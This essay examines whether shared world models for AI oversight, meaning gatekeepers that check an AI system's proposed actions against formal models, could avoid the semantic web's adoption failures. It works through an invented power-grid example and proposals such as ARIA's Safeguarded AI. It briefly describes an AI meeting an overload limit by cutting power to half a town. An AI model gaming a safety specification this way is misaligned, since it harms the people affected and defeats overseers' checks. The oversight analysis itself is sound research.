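# Can Shared Machine-Readable World Models for AI Oversight Survive the Semantic Web's Adoption Problems?

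## What is a shared world model, and what was the semantic web?

A shared world model is a machine-readable description of how some part of the world behaves, which several organisations build together and all rely on. Some plans for overseeing AI depend on such a model. Before an AI system acts, software would use the model to predict the action's likely effects, and would block the action if the risk of harm were too high. The semantic web is a programme, begun around 2001, to publish data on the web with formal meanings that software can reason over. It is the largest attempt so far to get independent organisations to describe the world in a common formal language, so its history is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether a shared world model could be built and maintained.

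### One power grid, three organisations

In an invented example, a grid operator runs a region's high-voltage lines and substations, and a company owns a gas-fired power plant there. A hospital draws its electricity from Substation B and keeps a diesel generator in case the supply fails. Substation B gets power from the gas plant next door and from the rest of the grid over Line 7, which can carry at most 80 megawatts. The operator knows the line's limit, the plant owner knows when the plant will stop for repairs, and only the hospital knows how much diesel is in its tank.

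A *world model*, in the sense that matters for oversight, is an explicit description of how some part of the world behaves, for use in predicting what an action would lead to. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it attached to learned simulators, video generators and even systems that choose actions. Models that predict the results of actions do have a common core, which one can write as

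p(next state | current state, action, environment)

The rule takes the current state of the world and a proposed action, and returns probabilities for what comes next. For the grid, the state would include which lines are in service, how much electricity the plant is producing and how much the town is using. The action might be "shut the plant down at noon". Such a model can leave out a great deal. Zhu's example is a model of the atmosphere, which covers what matters for forecasting the weather. Similarly, a model of the grid can omit the colour of the pylons.

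An *ontology* is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the rules that relate them. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy. *Ontology (Definition)* repeats a widely cited definition from the early 1990s, "explicit specification of a conceptualization", which means that someone has written down which objects and relationships they take to exist. An ontology of the grid would state, for example, that a hospital is a kind of load (a consumer of power), that each load has a substation that supplies it, and that a load depends on the lines that feed its substation.

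The power industry has found that this is worth writing down, even though it may look obvious. *Enabling Data Exchange and Data Integration with the Common Information Model* (Anderson, Stephan and McDermott, 2022), a guide from a US national laboratory, gives the example of an ordinary overhead line, which four common software packages call "Line", "AC Line", "Line Section" and "Branch Device Type: Line". Packages also differ in whether they give the line's impedance (roughly, its opposition to alternating current) in ohms, per unit of length or relative to a reference value. A typical utility runs hundreds of programs, and staff have to extract and convert data by hand to move it from one to another. The industry's remedy is the Common Information Model, an ontology that provides a shared vocabulary for the equipment.

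A *mapping* is a statement of how a term in one ontology relates to a term in another. The four names for a line need only a simple mapping. Mapping is harder if the plant owner calls a plant "available" when it can run at half power, but the operator uses the word only when the plant can run at full power. This is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between two parties' concepts that makes statements using one party's concepts hard to translate into the other's.

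### From facts to consequences

With the ontology and the facts in hand, a program can tell that the hospital depends on Line 7. It still cannot work out whether shutting the plant at noon would leave the hospital dark. For that it needs a *causal model*, a model of which variables influence which, so that it can predict the effect of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* adds that such a model also gives the truth or the probability of counterfactual claims, meaning claims about what would have happened if something had been different. For the example, three statements will do:

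- The flow on Line 7 equals the town's demand minus the plant's output.
- If the flow exceeds 80 megawatts, a protective switch disconnects the line and Substation B loses power.
- If Substation B loses power, the hospital's generator starts with a probability of 98%.

Suppose the town uses 100 megawatts at noon and 50 at night. The owner runs the plant at 40 megawatts by day and switches it off at night, when demand is low. Line 7 therefore carries 60 megawatts at noon and 50 at night, both well within its limit. In these records, the line has never been overloaded while the plant was off, so a program that learned only from them might predict that switching the plant off is safe.

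The causal model instead predicts an overload if someone shuts the plant at noon. Demand influences the plant's output, but output doesn't influence demand, so the town would keep using 100 megawatts, all of which would have to come over Line 7. The line would disconnect, and the hospital would have a 2% chance of losing power altogether. Statisticians write the probability of an overload when output is observed to be zero as P(overload | output = 0), which is zero in the records. They write the probability when someone sets output to zero from outside as P(overload | do(output = 0)), which is one at noon.

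The three organisations would need the ontology to be sure they all meant the same line and the same output, and the causal model to turn what each of them knows into a prediction. The ontology and causal model together would make a small shared world model if they were machine-readable and all three organisations contributed.

### Why a neural network's world model is something else

Large neural networks already predict the consequences of actions, often well. Zhu treats language models as implicit world models because the text they learn from is full of events, actions and results. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that this knowledge arises from training on prediction with a great deal of data, without anyone programming it in. The knowledge is spread across the network's numerical weights, so there is no entry for Line 7 that the operator could look up, dispute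 or correct. The hospital can mention its diesel in a prompt, but that informs only one conversation and doesn't change the model. A learned world model of this kind may be very accurate, but it is neither shared nor readable in the way the grid example requires.

Researchers can try to read a network's implicit world model from outside, but an experiment with chess suggests caution about the results. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, chose chess because its rules are known exactly. They trained 24 networks on sequences of moves, then had adversaries play legal moves designed to provoke illegal replies, and succeeded against every network. They also used probes, simple classifiers that reconstruct the positions of the pieces from a network's internal activity. In most of the networks, the reconstructed board had no causal role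 in predicting the next move. These networks were small, at 86 million parameters each, and earlier work on the board game Othello, which Balogh and Jelasity cite, did argue for a causal link. The chess result doesn't establish whether the same is true of larger systems, but it does show that a readable reconstruction can be the wrong thing to audit, because the network may not be using it.

### The vision of 2001

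The semantic web, by contrast, started with people writing the meanings down. *The Semantic Web* (2001), a *Scientific American* article by Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, described what they hoped the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented, would grow into.

"The Semantic Web" opens with an example in which software agents arrange physical therapy for Lucy and Pete's mother. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers and that trusted services rate highly, and compares their open appointments with Lucy's and Pete's schedules. Pete dislikes the first plan because he would have to drive across town in rush hour, so he has his own agent search again under stricter conditions. It finds a closer clinic almost immediately.

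The agents were not supposed to need much intelligence, because web pages would express their meaning in a form programs could use. The clinic's office manager, with no training in computer science, would use off-the-shelf software to mark up the clinic's site so that a program could tell that Dr. Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The system would have no central authority. Earlier knowledge-representation systems had made every user share one definition of "parent" or "vehicle", and Berners-Lee and colleagues thought such central control was stifling and, at scale, unmanageable. Agents would guard against bad information by asking for proofs. If an online service located an old acquaintance in Johannesburg, the user's computer could request the chain of reasoning behind the answer and check it.

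### Triples, rules and queries

Several standards made the vision usable. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, issued most of them. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, 2026) dates the early versions of RDF, the language for stating facts, to 1998 and 1999. OWL, the language for defining ontologies, followed in 2004, and the query language SPARQL in 2008.

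RDF breaks information into *triples*, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, much like a very short sentence. Here are three about the grid:

```
grid:SubstationB   grid:fedBy         grid:Line7 .
hosp:MainSite      grid:suppliedBy    grid:SubstationB .
hosp:MainSite      hosp:dieselHours   24 .
```

The prefixes "grid:" and "hosp:" stand for web addresses that belong to the operator and the hospital. The operator publishes the first triple on its own site and the hospital publishes the other two. A set of triples forms a *graph*, a network in which subjects and objects are the nodes and predicates are the links between them.

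The long names behind the prefixes keep software from confusing different things that share a label. Berners-Lee and colleagues imagine a firm that sends clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The firm's database has an "address" for each customer, but these are billing addresses and many are post office boxes, so some clowns are sent to post offices. Using different web identifiers for mailing addresses and street addresses would let software tell them apart. Identifiers can also be shared across organisations. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) notes that anyone may reuse an existing identifier to refer to the same thing, and that a vocabulary becomes more valuable as more people do so. In the example, the hospital has reused the operator's name for Substation B.

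RDF alone attaches no meaning to "suppliedBy". A companion language, RDF Schema, lets the operator declare that the subject of any "suppliedBy" triple is a load and its object a substation. OWL goes further. It can declare that one publisher's "zip code" is equivalent to another's "postal code", which is a mapping in its simplest form, or that two relations chain together to make a third. The operator's ontology might contain this rule:

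*If x is suppliedBy y, and y is fedBy z, then x dependsOn z.*

A reasoning program can now collect both publishers' files. From the hospital it learns that the main site gets its power from Substation B, and from the operator that Line 7 feeds Substation B. Applying the rule, it adds a new triple:

```
hosp:MainSite      grid:dependsOn     grid:Line7 .
```

Neither organisation had published this, since the operator's file does not mention the hospital and the hospital's file does not mention Line 7. The 2001 article describes a program that similarly infers that a Cornell University address, being in Ithaca, must be in New York State and should follow US formatting. But OWL treats anything nobody has stated as unknown, so the new triple leaves open whether a second line also feeds the substation.

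SPARQL is how a user puts questions to a graph. An engineer who wants to take Line 7 out of service for a day could ask which sites depend on it and how long their diesel would last:

```
SELECT ?site ?hours
WHERE { ?site grid:dependsOn grid:Line7 .
        ?site hosp:dieselHours ?hours . }
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the software to fill in. It searches the combined graph, including the inferred triple, and returns the hospital's main site and 24 hours. A *SPARQL endpoint* is a public service that answers such queries over a linked-data collection.

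All this works only if the engineer's software can find both files. Berners-Lee (2006), in *Linked Data*, set out four rules for publishers with that in mind:

1. Give things web identifiers as names.
2. Choose identifiers that people can look up over the ordinary web.
3. When someone looks one up, return useful information in the standard formats.
4. Include links to other identifiers, so that people can discover more.

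*Linked data* is data published this way. A program that finds "grid:SubstationB" in the hospital's file can look up the name and retrieve data about Line 7 from the operator's site. Berners-Lee thought the main benefit was that people could reuse data in ways the publisher had not expected. But he also noted that people can follow a link in both directions only if both publishers store the same statement, and that keeping the two copies consistent takes coordination.

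### The parallel and its limits

A shared world model for AI oversight would similarly require organisations with different owners and purposes to publish in a common formal language, use each other's identifiers or supply mappings, and keep doing so. Its *upkeep* is the continuing work of correcting, updating, hosting and re-mapping it after its first release. If the operator moves the hospital's supply to another substation and nobody edits the triples, software will keep inferring that the hospital depends on Line 7.

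The power industry already uses semantic web languages to express part of such a model. The *Common Grid Model Exchange Standard (CGMES) Library* is a collection of specifications from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. It includes vocabularies in RDF Schema and constraints in SHACL, a language for checking that data have the required form. These cover possible equipment failures, availability schedules and the remedial actions open to an operator. ENTSO-E approved a new release in September 2026. The operators exchange a description of the grid, and separate simulation software makes the predictions.

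Most semantic-web data never had to support predictions. It records facts that a program can look up, such as a clinic's opening hours. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a prominent proposal for AI oversight, calls for a world model that can answer questions about what would happen as a result of an AI system's output. The model should cover every future effect that bears on safety and err on the side of caution where feasible. The paper also ranks ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide, and it places causal models that human experts have fully audited well above a black-box simulator. Standard OWL, the semantic web's ontology language, has no probabilities and no "do" operator, which causal models use to represent interventions.

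A shared world model for AI oversight can also tolerate less error than the semantic web could. Berners-Lee described his four rules as "expectations of behavior" and wrote that breaking them destroys nothing and only wastes a chance to connect data. The 2001 article accepted that some questions would be unanswerable in exchange for versatility, and noted that the web had been able to grow so fast because it tolerated broken links. That tradeoff is sensible for booking a physiotherapist, where the worst outcome is a longer drive. It is much worse when a program checks the hospital's entry to decide whether an AI system may shut down the plant, and the entry still shows 24 hours of diesel although the tank has been empty since last week.

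## How would a shared world model be used to check an AI system?

Suppose the gas plant's owner uses an AI system to schedule repairs, and the system proposes shutting the plant down at 3 a.m. on Tuesday. A *gatekeeper* would sit between the AI system and the plant's controls and allow the shutdown only if it passed a check against the world model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by Dalrymple and colleagues, divides this check among three components. The world model predicts the shutdown's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the predicted effects meet the specification.

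### From a proposal to a verdict

The paper's world model can return several probability distributions over what happens next, because some uncertainties have no known probability. Economists call these uncertainties Knightian, and human behaviour is the main example. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. They suggest that the model should list what people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should require the action to be safe in every listed case.

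For the grid, the model might specify only that the town will use between 40 and 60 megawatts at 3 a.m. With the plant off, Line 7 would have to carry all of it, and the whole range is below the line's 80-megawatt limit. A vaguer model is easier to defend but blocks more actions. If the operator cautiously widened the range to between 40 and 90, for example, the check would fail and the plant could not close for repairs even at night.

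The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. Here it could require that a shutdown have at most a 0.001 probability of overloading Line 7. Engineers often write narrow specifications like this for automatic controllers. But an AI system could satisfy this one by reducing the flow on the line by cutting off supply to half the town. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

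The paper also sketches a broader definition of harm that uses a causal model. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. With uninterrupted power as the default, cutting off half the town is clearly harmful. Somebody has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome, though, and a hospital and a power company may well choose differently. The paper offers the definition as a starting point and concedes that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

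The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether an AI system or action meets the safety specification according to the world model. It might produce a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that gets closer to the right answer the longer the verifier runs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least an 8 for a strong guarantee. Ordinary testing falls well short of that, even when software generates the tests and searches for failures. At level 8, the verifier can report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

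Proofs are usually much harder to find than to check. The plant owner's computers might take days to find a proof that a maintenance schedule is safe, and the hospital could then check the proof with a few hundred lines of code that its own staff had inspected. Dalrymple and colleagues think this would help organisations cooperate even if they don't trust one another, and they compare it to nuclear treaties, which some countries ratified partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. Developers could verify a whole system before releasing it, or have a gatekeeper check each of its actions.

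### What the guarantee covers

The hospital would still have to trust the model, because the proof only shows that the shutdown is safe if the world behaves as the model describes. A proof that relies on the backup generator stays valid even if the diesel entry is out of date.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved an AI system safe for n steps, the system will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

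(1 − ε)ⁿ

An AI system that makes one decision an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year. The formula guarantees only a 42% chance of a year without a violation if ε is one in 10,000, and a 99% chance if ε is one in a million. The real chances could be much better, since many errors in a model do no harm. But ε has to come from outside the proof, and in a shared model it would depend on how carefully each contributor kept its part up to date.

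One objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. That seems right, although a long list of explicit assumptions can also give a false impression of completeness. They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system's network, in a form that nobody could audit or share.

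The paper's more practical answer to model error is to keep monitoring after the gatekeeper has approved an action. If the model allows for 40 to 60 megawatts at 3 a.m. and the meters show 75, a monitor can detect that the model is wrong before anything fails and hand control to a simpler backup system. A backup is useful because switching everything off is not always safe, as with a self-driving car in traffic. The organisations can also approve the AI system for a week at a time, so that the verifier only has to check a short period ahead and nobody relies on an old proof.

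Even with a perfect world model, a gatekeeper would reject some safe proposals. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for gatekeepers that read an AI system's program and decide whether it may run. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and shuts the plant down at noon if it ever finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. If a gatekeeper approves programs only on machine-checkable evidence and never approves an unsafe one, it will fail to approve some safe programs, however long its rulebook.

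This matters less for the grid because a plan to close a plant on Tuesday night has an obvious time limit. Any program with a time limit can be checked, although the checker may have to run it for nearly the whole period. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle also found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. A gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The three organisations could agree that certain routine shutdowns must go through, and accept that the gatekeeper will block some unusual but harmless plans.

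### One model or many

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" leaves open who would build the world model. Two earlier proposals answer that question in nearly opposite ways.

The Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple proposed before the 2024 paper, has a single formal model. *Gaia Network* (Kaufmann and Leventov, 2023) describes the plan as using AI systems a little short of human-level generality to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI system inside the simulation and formally verify that it respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophes. AI services called modellers would draw on human ideas to propose descriptions of real-world data, and would gradually extend a common ontology that people could understand. Version-control software would record each change to the causal model and let contributors work on separate copies before merging them.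 A second version-control system would hold people's preferences.

Under this plan, the operator, the plant owner and the hospital would all submit changes to one model, and the gatekeeper would consult whichever version they had accepted. Kaufmann and Leventov share the plan's goals but doubt that its institutions could exist. They can't tell who would train the AI systems that carry out the plans, what legal status those systems would have, or why scientists and companies would contribute. Thousands of scientists work together in big physics collaborations such as CERN, but Kaufmann and Leventov think it implausible that this way of working could grow a thousandfold.

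Their own proposal, the Gaia Network, resembles the web, with causal models in place of pages. Each model has a stated subject, which can range from one field to all farms. Organisations host models of whatever they know best, and several models of the same thing can compete. Users choose the one that predicts best for them. The common protocol requires little more than a machine-readable statement of what the model is about and a form that works with Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. The operator could host a model of Line 7, the hospital could host one of its backup supply, and each could query the other's while keeping control of its own.

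Kaufmann and Leventov also want the network to credit each contribution according to how much it reduces *free energy*, which is roughly the mismatch between a model's beliefs and the evidence. A contribution that improved many other models would earn a lot of credit, and the credit could eventually become a price. They argue that this would draw in businesses and scientists who have no interest in AI safety, and that the network would get better at filtering out bad contributions as it grew.

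The company Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each Fangorn node represents one piece of land. It picks a suitable local model and the relevant data, estimates the model's parameters, predicts how the land will develop and, where the model allows, recommends what to do. It then shares its estimates with other nodes, so soil estimates from one farm can improve predictions for another. The developers used ChatGPT to turn scientific papers, field reports and conversations with experts into a probabilistic program. The data came from satellites and the projects' own reports. One partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led projects in Colombia.

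According to Kaufmann and Leventov, the pilot's users kept calling to ask for a finished product, but the company didn't have the money to make one. The prototype is evidence that a small group can build a shared predictive model and find it useful. However, farmers and funders used it to learn about land, and nobody used it to decide whether an AI system could act. Digital Gaia also had not fully implemented or tested the accounting system or the trust models, which would estimate how likely a contribution is to be bogus. Its developers considered these unnecessary in a small controlled pilot, but they would matter in open use, where they would have to attract strangers to the network and protect it from bogus contributions.

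In the comments on the proposal, a reader pointed out that people could already build Gaia's example applications without a network, and asked what the network would add. This is the cold-start problem, in which a network is worth joining only when others have joined. In one reply, the authors conceded that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage. They suggested that companies first build separate applications and discuss a common protocol once they had grown large enough for sharing to be obviously valuable. In another reply, they used the pilot to argue that farmers benefit from the first day because their models start with parameters from published science, and that each new farm then improves the estimates for everyone.

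Neither reply quite solves the problem. The first-day benefit comes from a good model of one's own farm, which a company could sell without connecting it to anything. Waiting until applications are large would give companies a better reason to connect, but by then each would have years of data and code built on its own concepts, so mapping between them would take more work.

### When the models disagree

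Competing models are also harder for a gatekeeper to handle than for a farmer, who can use whichever model has worked best so far. If the plant owner could choose which model to check its AI system against, it would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. So the organisations need a rule for turning several predictions into one verdict.

Suppose the operator, the plant owner and the hospital each have a model of what happens on Line 7 when the plant shuts down at night. The operator's model is based on years of quiet nights and gives an overload probability of 0.00001. The plant owner's model allows for sudden cold weather and gives 0.0001. The hospital has noticed that a new data centre next door sometimes runs unannounced equipment tests at night, which draw another 35 megawatts. Added to the usual 50, that would exceed the line's limit, so the hospital's model gives 0.01. The organisations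 have weighted each model by how likely it is to be correct.

| Model | Weight | Probability of overload | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Plant owner's | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Hospital's | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.000118 |

The weighted average is about 0.00012, below the limit of 0.001, so a gatekeeper that uses the average approves the shutdown. A gatekeeper that requires every model to meet the limit blocks the shutdown, because the hospital's figure is ten times the limit. Both gatekeepers use the same models, evidence and safety specification. Definition 3.1 of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" would allow either rule, since it accepts both a probability distribution over world models and a plain set of them.

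If the organisations average their models' estimates, they have to agree on the weights. The hospital's model, which they trust least, has a weight of 1% but contributes about 85% of the average, so the result depends mainly on that weight. It would have to be nearly 10% for the average to reach the limit. A small organisation that knows something the others don't can therefore be right and still be overruled, unless it persuades them to give its model much more weight.

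Under the worst-case rule, nobody has to agree on weights, and the hospital can protect itself without convincing anyone. But any contributor can block any action by submitting a sufficiently pessimistic model, and this becomes more likely as more organisations join. Organisations would then argue about which models to include instead of how much weight each deserves. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, because if the plant has a cracked turbine, keeping it running may be riskier than shutting it down.

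The two larger proposals favor different kinds of models. Kaufmann and Leventov would start with ordinary Bayesian models, which suit averaging. The Open Agency Architecture calls for *infra-Bayesian* models, which contain a set of probability distributions so that a planner can prepare for the worst of them. Kaufmann and Leventov are open to adopting infra-Bayesian models once the software exists.

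In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members have rival theories, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, a vote can approve something harmful. Listening only to the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it ignores that some members are more credible than others. Their method is a compromise in which caution depends on plausibility. In one version, the gatekeeper multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as the upper limit on the risk.

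The last column of the table shows these products, and the hospital's is 11 times the next largest. The gatekeeper would therefore use the hospital's prediction of 0.01 and block the shutdown. If the weight of the hospital's model fell below about 0.0009, the other models' products would be larger and the gatekeeper would stop blocking it. A model with a 1% chance of being right could therefore block everything, although one organisation's far-fetched model could not.

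Evidence should eventually settle the weights, but this takes a long time for rare events. Even if the hospital is right, 99 in 100 night-time shutdowns will cause no overload. After 100 shutdowns without an overload, Bayes' rule would reduce the weight of the hospital's model only from 1% to about 0.4%. Getting the weight below 0.09% would take about 240 such shutdowns, or 20 years at one a month. Bengio and colleagues prove that their limit is always valid once there is enough data, but they don't show how much is enough. Their proof also requires that one of the candidate theories is true and that the data are independent samples from an unchanging world. They derive other limits for data that don't meet this last condition. None of the limits helps if the true theory is missing, as it would be if nobody had included the data centre in the model.

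### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple that aimed to build a working gatekeeper. Under the original plan, from early 2024, one group of teams would create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools, and other teams would try the results on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

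In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award just before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. More likely than not, none of the applicants would have won. ARIA redirected the money to the tools, which Dalrymple wanted to extend from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and "more informal knowledge".

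ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the demonstrations were meant to offer a much less risky way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access. That plan assumed companies might not make high-risk systems openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. Customers who can use a powerful AI system directly have less reason to accept a gatekeeper that sometimes refuses.

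The physical projects already under way continued, and one of them gives an idea of how much work it takes to model even a single industry. A team led by the start-up HASH studied medicine supply chains by interviewing more than 80 people who work in them and building a library of mathematical models of the processes they described.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), "Timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely." The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to advanced AI, but its tools could still serve a gatekeeper. They include a *meta-ontology*, Ammann's term for a common foundation in which people could express and combine many kinds of model. For example, an electrical engineer might describe the grid with differential equations, while a hospital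 planner might describe the hospital's generators with a diagram of states and transitions. It is currently difficult to prove anything about the two models together. The meta-ontology would use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to treat both as diagrams of objects and relations. It would handle known probabilities as well as Knightian uncertainty.

Ammann compares the ambition for the meta-ontology to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Relational databases gave companies a common way to store and query tables, but two companies can still use the same column name for different things. Similarly, the plant owner and the operator could write flawless models in ARIA's language and still disagree about whether a plant at half power is "available".

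The planned software would go further than the semantic web's standards in handling changes. Contributors, many of them AI agents, would work on their own copies of a model. When two changes conflicted, the software would identify the constraint they had broken, whereas ordinary version control only shows which lines of text differ. It could also reject a change without a valid proof. This would catch many mistakes of logic, but not an out-of-date diesel reading that contradicts nothing else in the model.

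ARIA still says the tools are meant to provide a common language and platform for maintaining formal world models. Its *Funded projects* page lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, including one on world models made of events and their relations. The newest funding is narrower. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page advertises £20 million for cybersecurity, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other experts will then try to break the software. The first round of applications closed on 1 July 2026, after which ARIA began accepting proposals continuously. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will name the first winners "in the coming months".

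Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the need is urgent and a failed defence shows up quickly, but it will produce less evidence about shared world models than the grid would. In the check on AI-written software that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the world model consists of the inputs the program can expect and the things an attacker can do, which one team can write down. A model of the grid needs facts that only the operator, the owner and the hospital have, and all three must keep supplying them.

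Ammann treats cooperation between organisations as an unsolved part of the programme. A regulator that accepts a company's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in use, and a company may want to prove something without revealing confidential data. Ammann also lists as an open question who will maintain, document and govern the open-source tools after the programme ends in late 2027.

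## Why did so few organisations adopt the semantic web?

About half of all websites now contain some data in a semantic web format, but most of that data consists of simple labels for search engines. Far fewer organisations adopted the parts that a shared world model would need, such as common identifiers for things in the world, links to other publishers' data, and formal rules that software can reason with.

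Critics and supporters have blamed weak incentives, a lack of applications, poor tools, unreliable publishers, disagreement over ontologies, and competition from simpler formats. The right remedy depends on which of these explanations are correct. Better software could fix poor tools, but it couldn't give a hospital a reason to publish how much diesel it has.

### Doctorow's objections

The writer Cory Doctorow raised several of these problems within months of the *Scientific American* article. In *Metacrap*, Doctorow (2001) imagined washing machine makers agreeing on a common vocabulary for size, capacity, energy use and price, so that a shopper could search every maker's catalogue at once. He called a world full of such reliable metadata (data that describes other data) "a pipe-dream".

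Some of his objections concern the difficulty of agreeing on a shared way to describe things. A company that sells small, efficient machines would put energy use at the top of the hierarchy, while a company that sells flashy ones would start with colour. Any common measure favours whoever scores well on it, so competitors will fight over which one to use. His other objections concern the people who enter the data. They lie when they gain from it, don't bother entering data when they gain nothing, make mistakes, and misjudge their own behaviour.

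His best example is from eBay, where sellers lost money if they misspelled a product's name, because buyers couldn't find the listing. A search for "plam" still turned up nine "Plam Pilots". A good incentive therefore doesn't guarantee good data, even when the task is only to spell a word.

Doctorow still saw a use for metadata, but he trusted what software observes more than what people declare. When families recorded their own television viewing in log-books, they claimed to watch a lot of *Masterpiece Theater*, but set-top boxes later showed otherwise. On the grid, a sensor in the hospital's tank would similarly be more reliable than an employee's entry. But no sensor can detect that a plant's owner intends to close it in March, so a world model would still depend partly on declarations.

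### What the insiders thought

Doctorow argued mostly from anecdotes. In May 2019 Aidan Hogan, who later co-wrote "Unrethinking the Semantic Web", surveyed W3C's semantic web mailing list for *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*. His questionnaire covered ten criticisms, which he had condensed from Doctorow's essay and several later articles. Most of the 113 respondents rated their own expertise as strong. About 64% had worked on the semantic web in academia and 42% in industry, including some who had done both.

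They scored each criticism twice. For how true it was in 2019, 1 meant "completely agree" and 5 meant "completely disagree". For the future, 1 meant an insurmountable obstacle and 5 meant no obstacle, so low scores are unfavourable to the semantic web in both columns.

| Criticism of the semantic web | Average for 2019 | Average for the future |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks usable tools | 2.14 | 2.93 |
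| There are too few incentives to adopt it | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| It depends too much on reliable publishers | 2.56 | 2.80 |
| Its standards are too verbose | 2.99 | 3.24 |
| It depends too much on agreement over ontologies | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| It addresses a niche problem | 3.20 | 3.24 |
| It will not scale | 3.29 | 3.19 |
| Publishing the data costs too much | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| Decentralisation costs too much | 3.52 | 3.18 |
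| Machine learning will make it redundant | 3.84 | 3.63 |

None of the respondents thought the 2001 vision had been completely realised. About three quarters agreed that the tools were poor, and about two thirds that incentives were too weak. They split almost evenly on ontologies, with 44 agreeing and 47 disagreeing. They expected the tools to improve and saw weak incentives as the most serious future obstacle, although only nine called it insurmountable.

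The respondents had used the tools and had good reason to be generous, so their admissions carry weight. But the survey probably missed companies that considered the semantic web and decided against it, because they are unlikely to subscribe to the mailing list. Hogan himself warns of a bias in favour of the technology, and supporters may find it easier to blame unfinished software than the idea. The survey also measured whether people thought a criticism was true, not whether it explains low adoption. For example, the tools might be poor because few customers wanted them.

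The score for machine learning is now the most out of date. In a 2017 contest that Hogan cites, the best systems for turning English text into a structured knowledge base scored only 0.58 out of 1. Language models can now find a clinic's opening hours on its ordinary web page, which removes one of the original reasons for marking them up.

### Schema.org as a test

Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling the contents of web pages, offers better evidence than the survey on the causes of low adoption. It uses the same data model as linked data, but its founders changed the incentives and made publishing much easier. The main source for its history is *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who all worked on it.

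Before schema.org, Yahoo and then Google began to show extra details in search results for sites that labelled their data. The program covered about ten subjects, such as recipes and events, and a few hundred thousand sites joined. But each subject had its own vocabulary, and the search engines recommended different ones, so most webmasters were confused and added no labels.

In 2011 Google, Bing and Yahoo agreed on a single vocabulary, and the Russian search engine Yandex joined later. Before the agreement, the reward had attracted hundreds of thousands of sites. Four years after the launch, Guha and colleagues estimated that at least 12 million sites were using the shared vocabulary. Some of this growth may have come from website software, which also began adding the labels automatically during those years.

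Linked data never had an equivalent reward. Its supporters persuaded organisations to publish data by promising that applications would follow, but developers had little reason to build applications until there was useful data. Few applications appeared, and many datasets later went offline. Search engines avoided this wait because they already had users and could display a site's data soon after it was published. Guha and colleagues note that earlier successes, such as news feeds and electronic contact cards, also had a widely used kind of application to read them.

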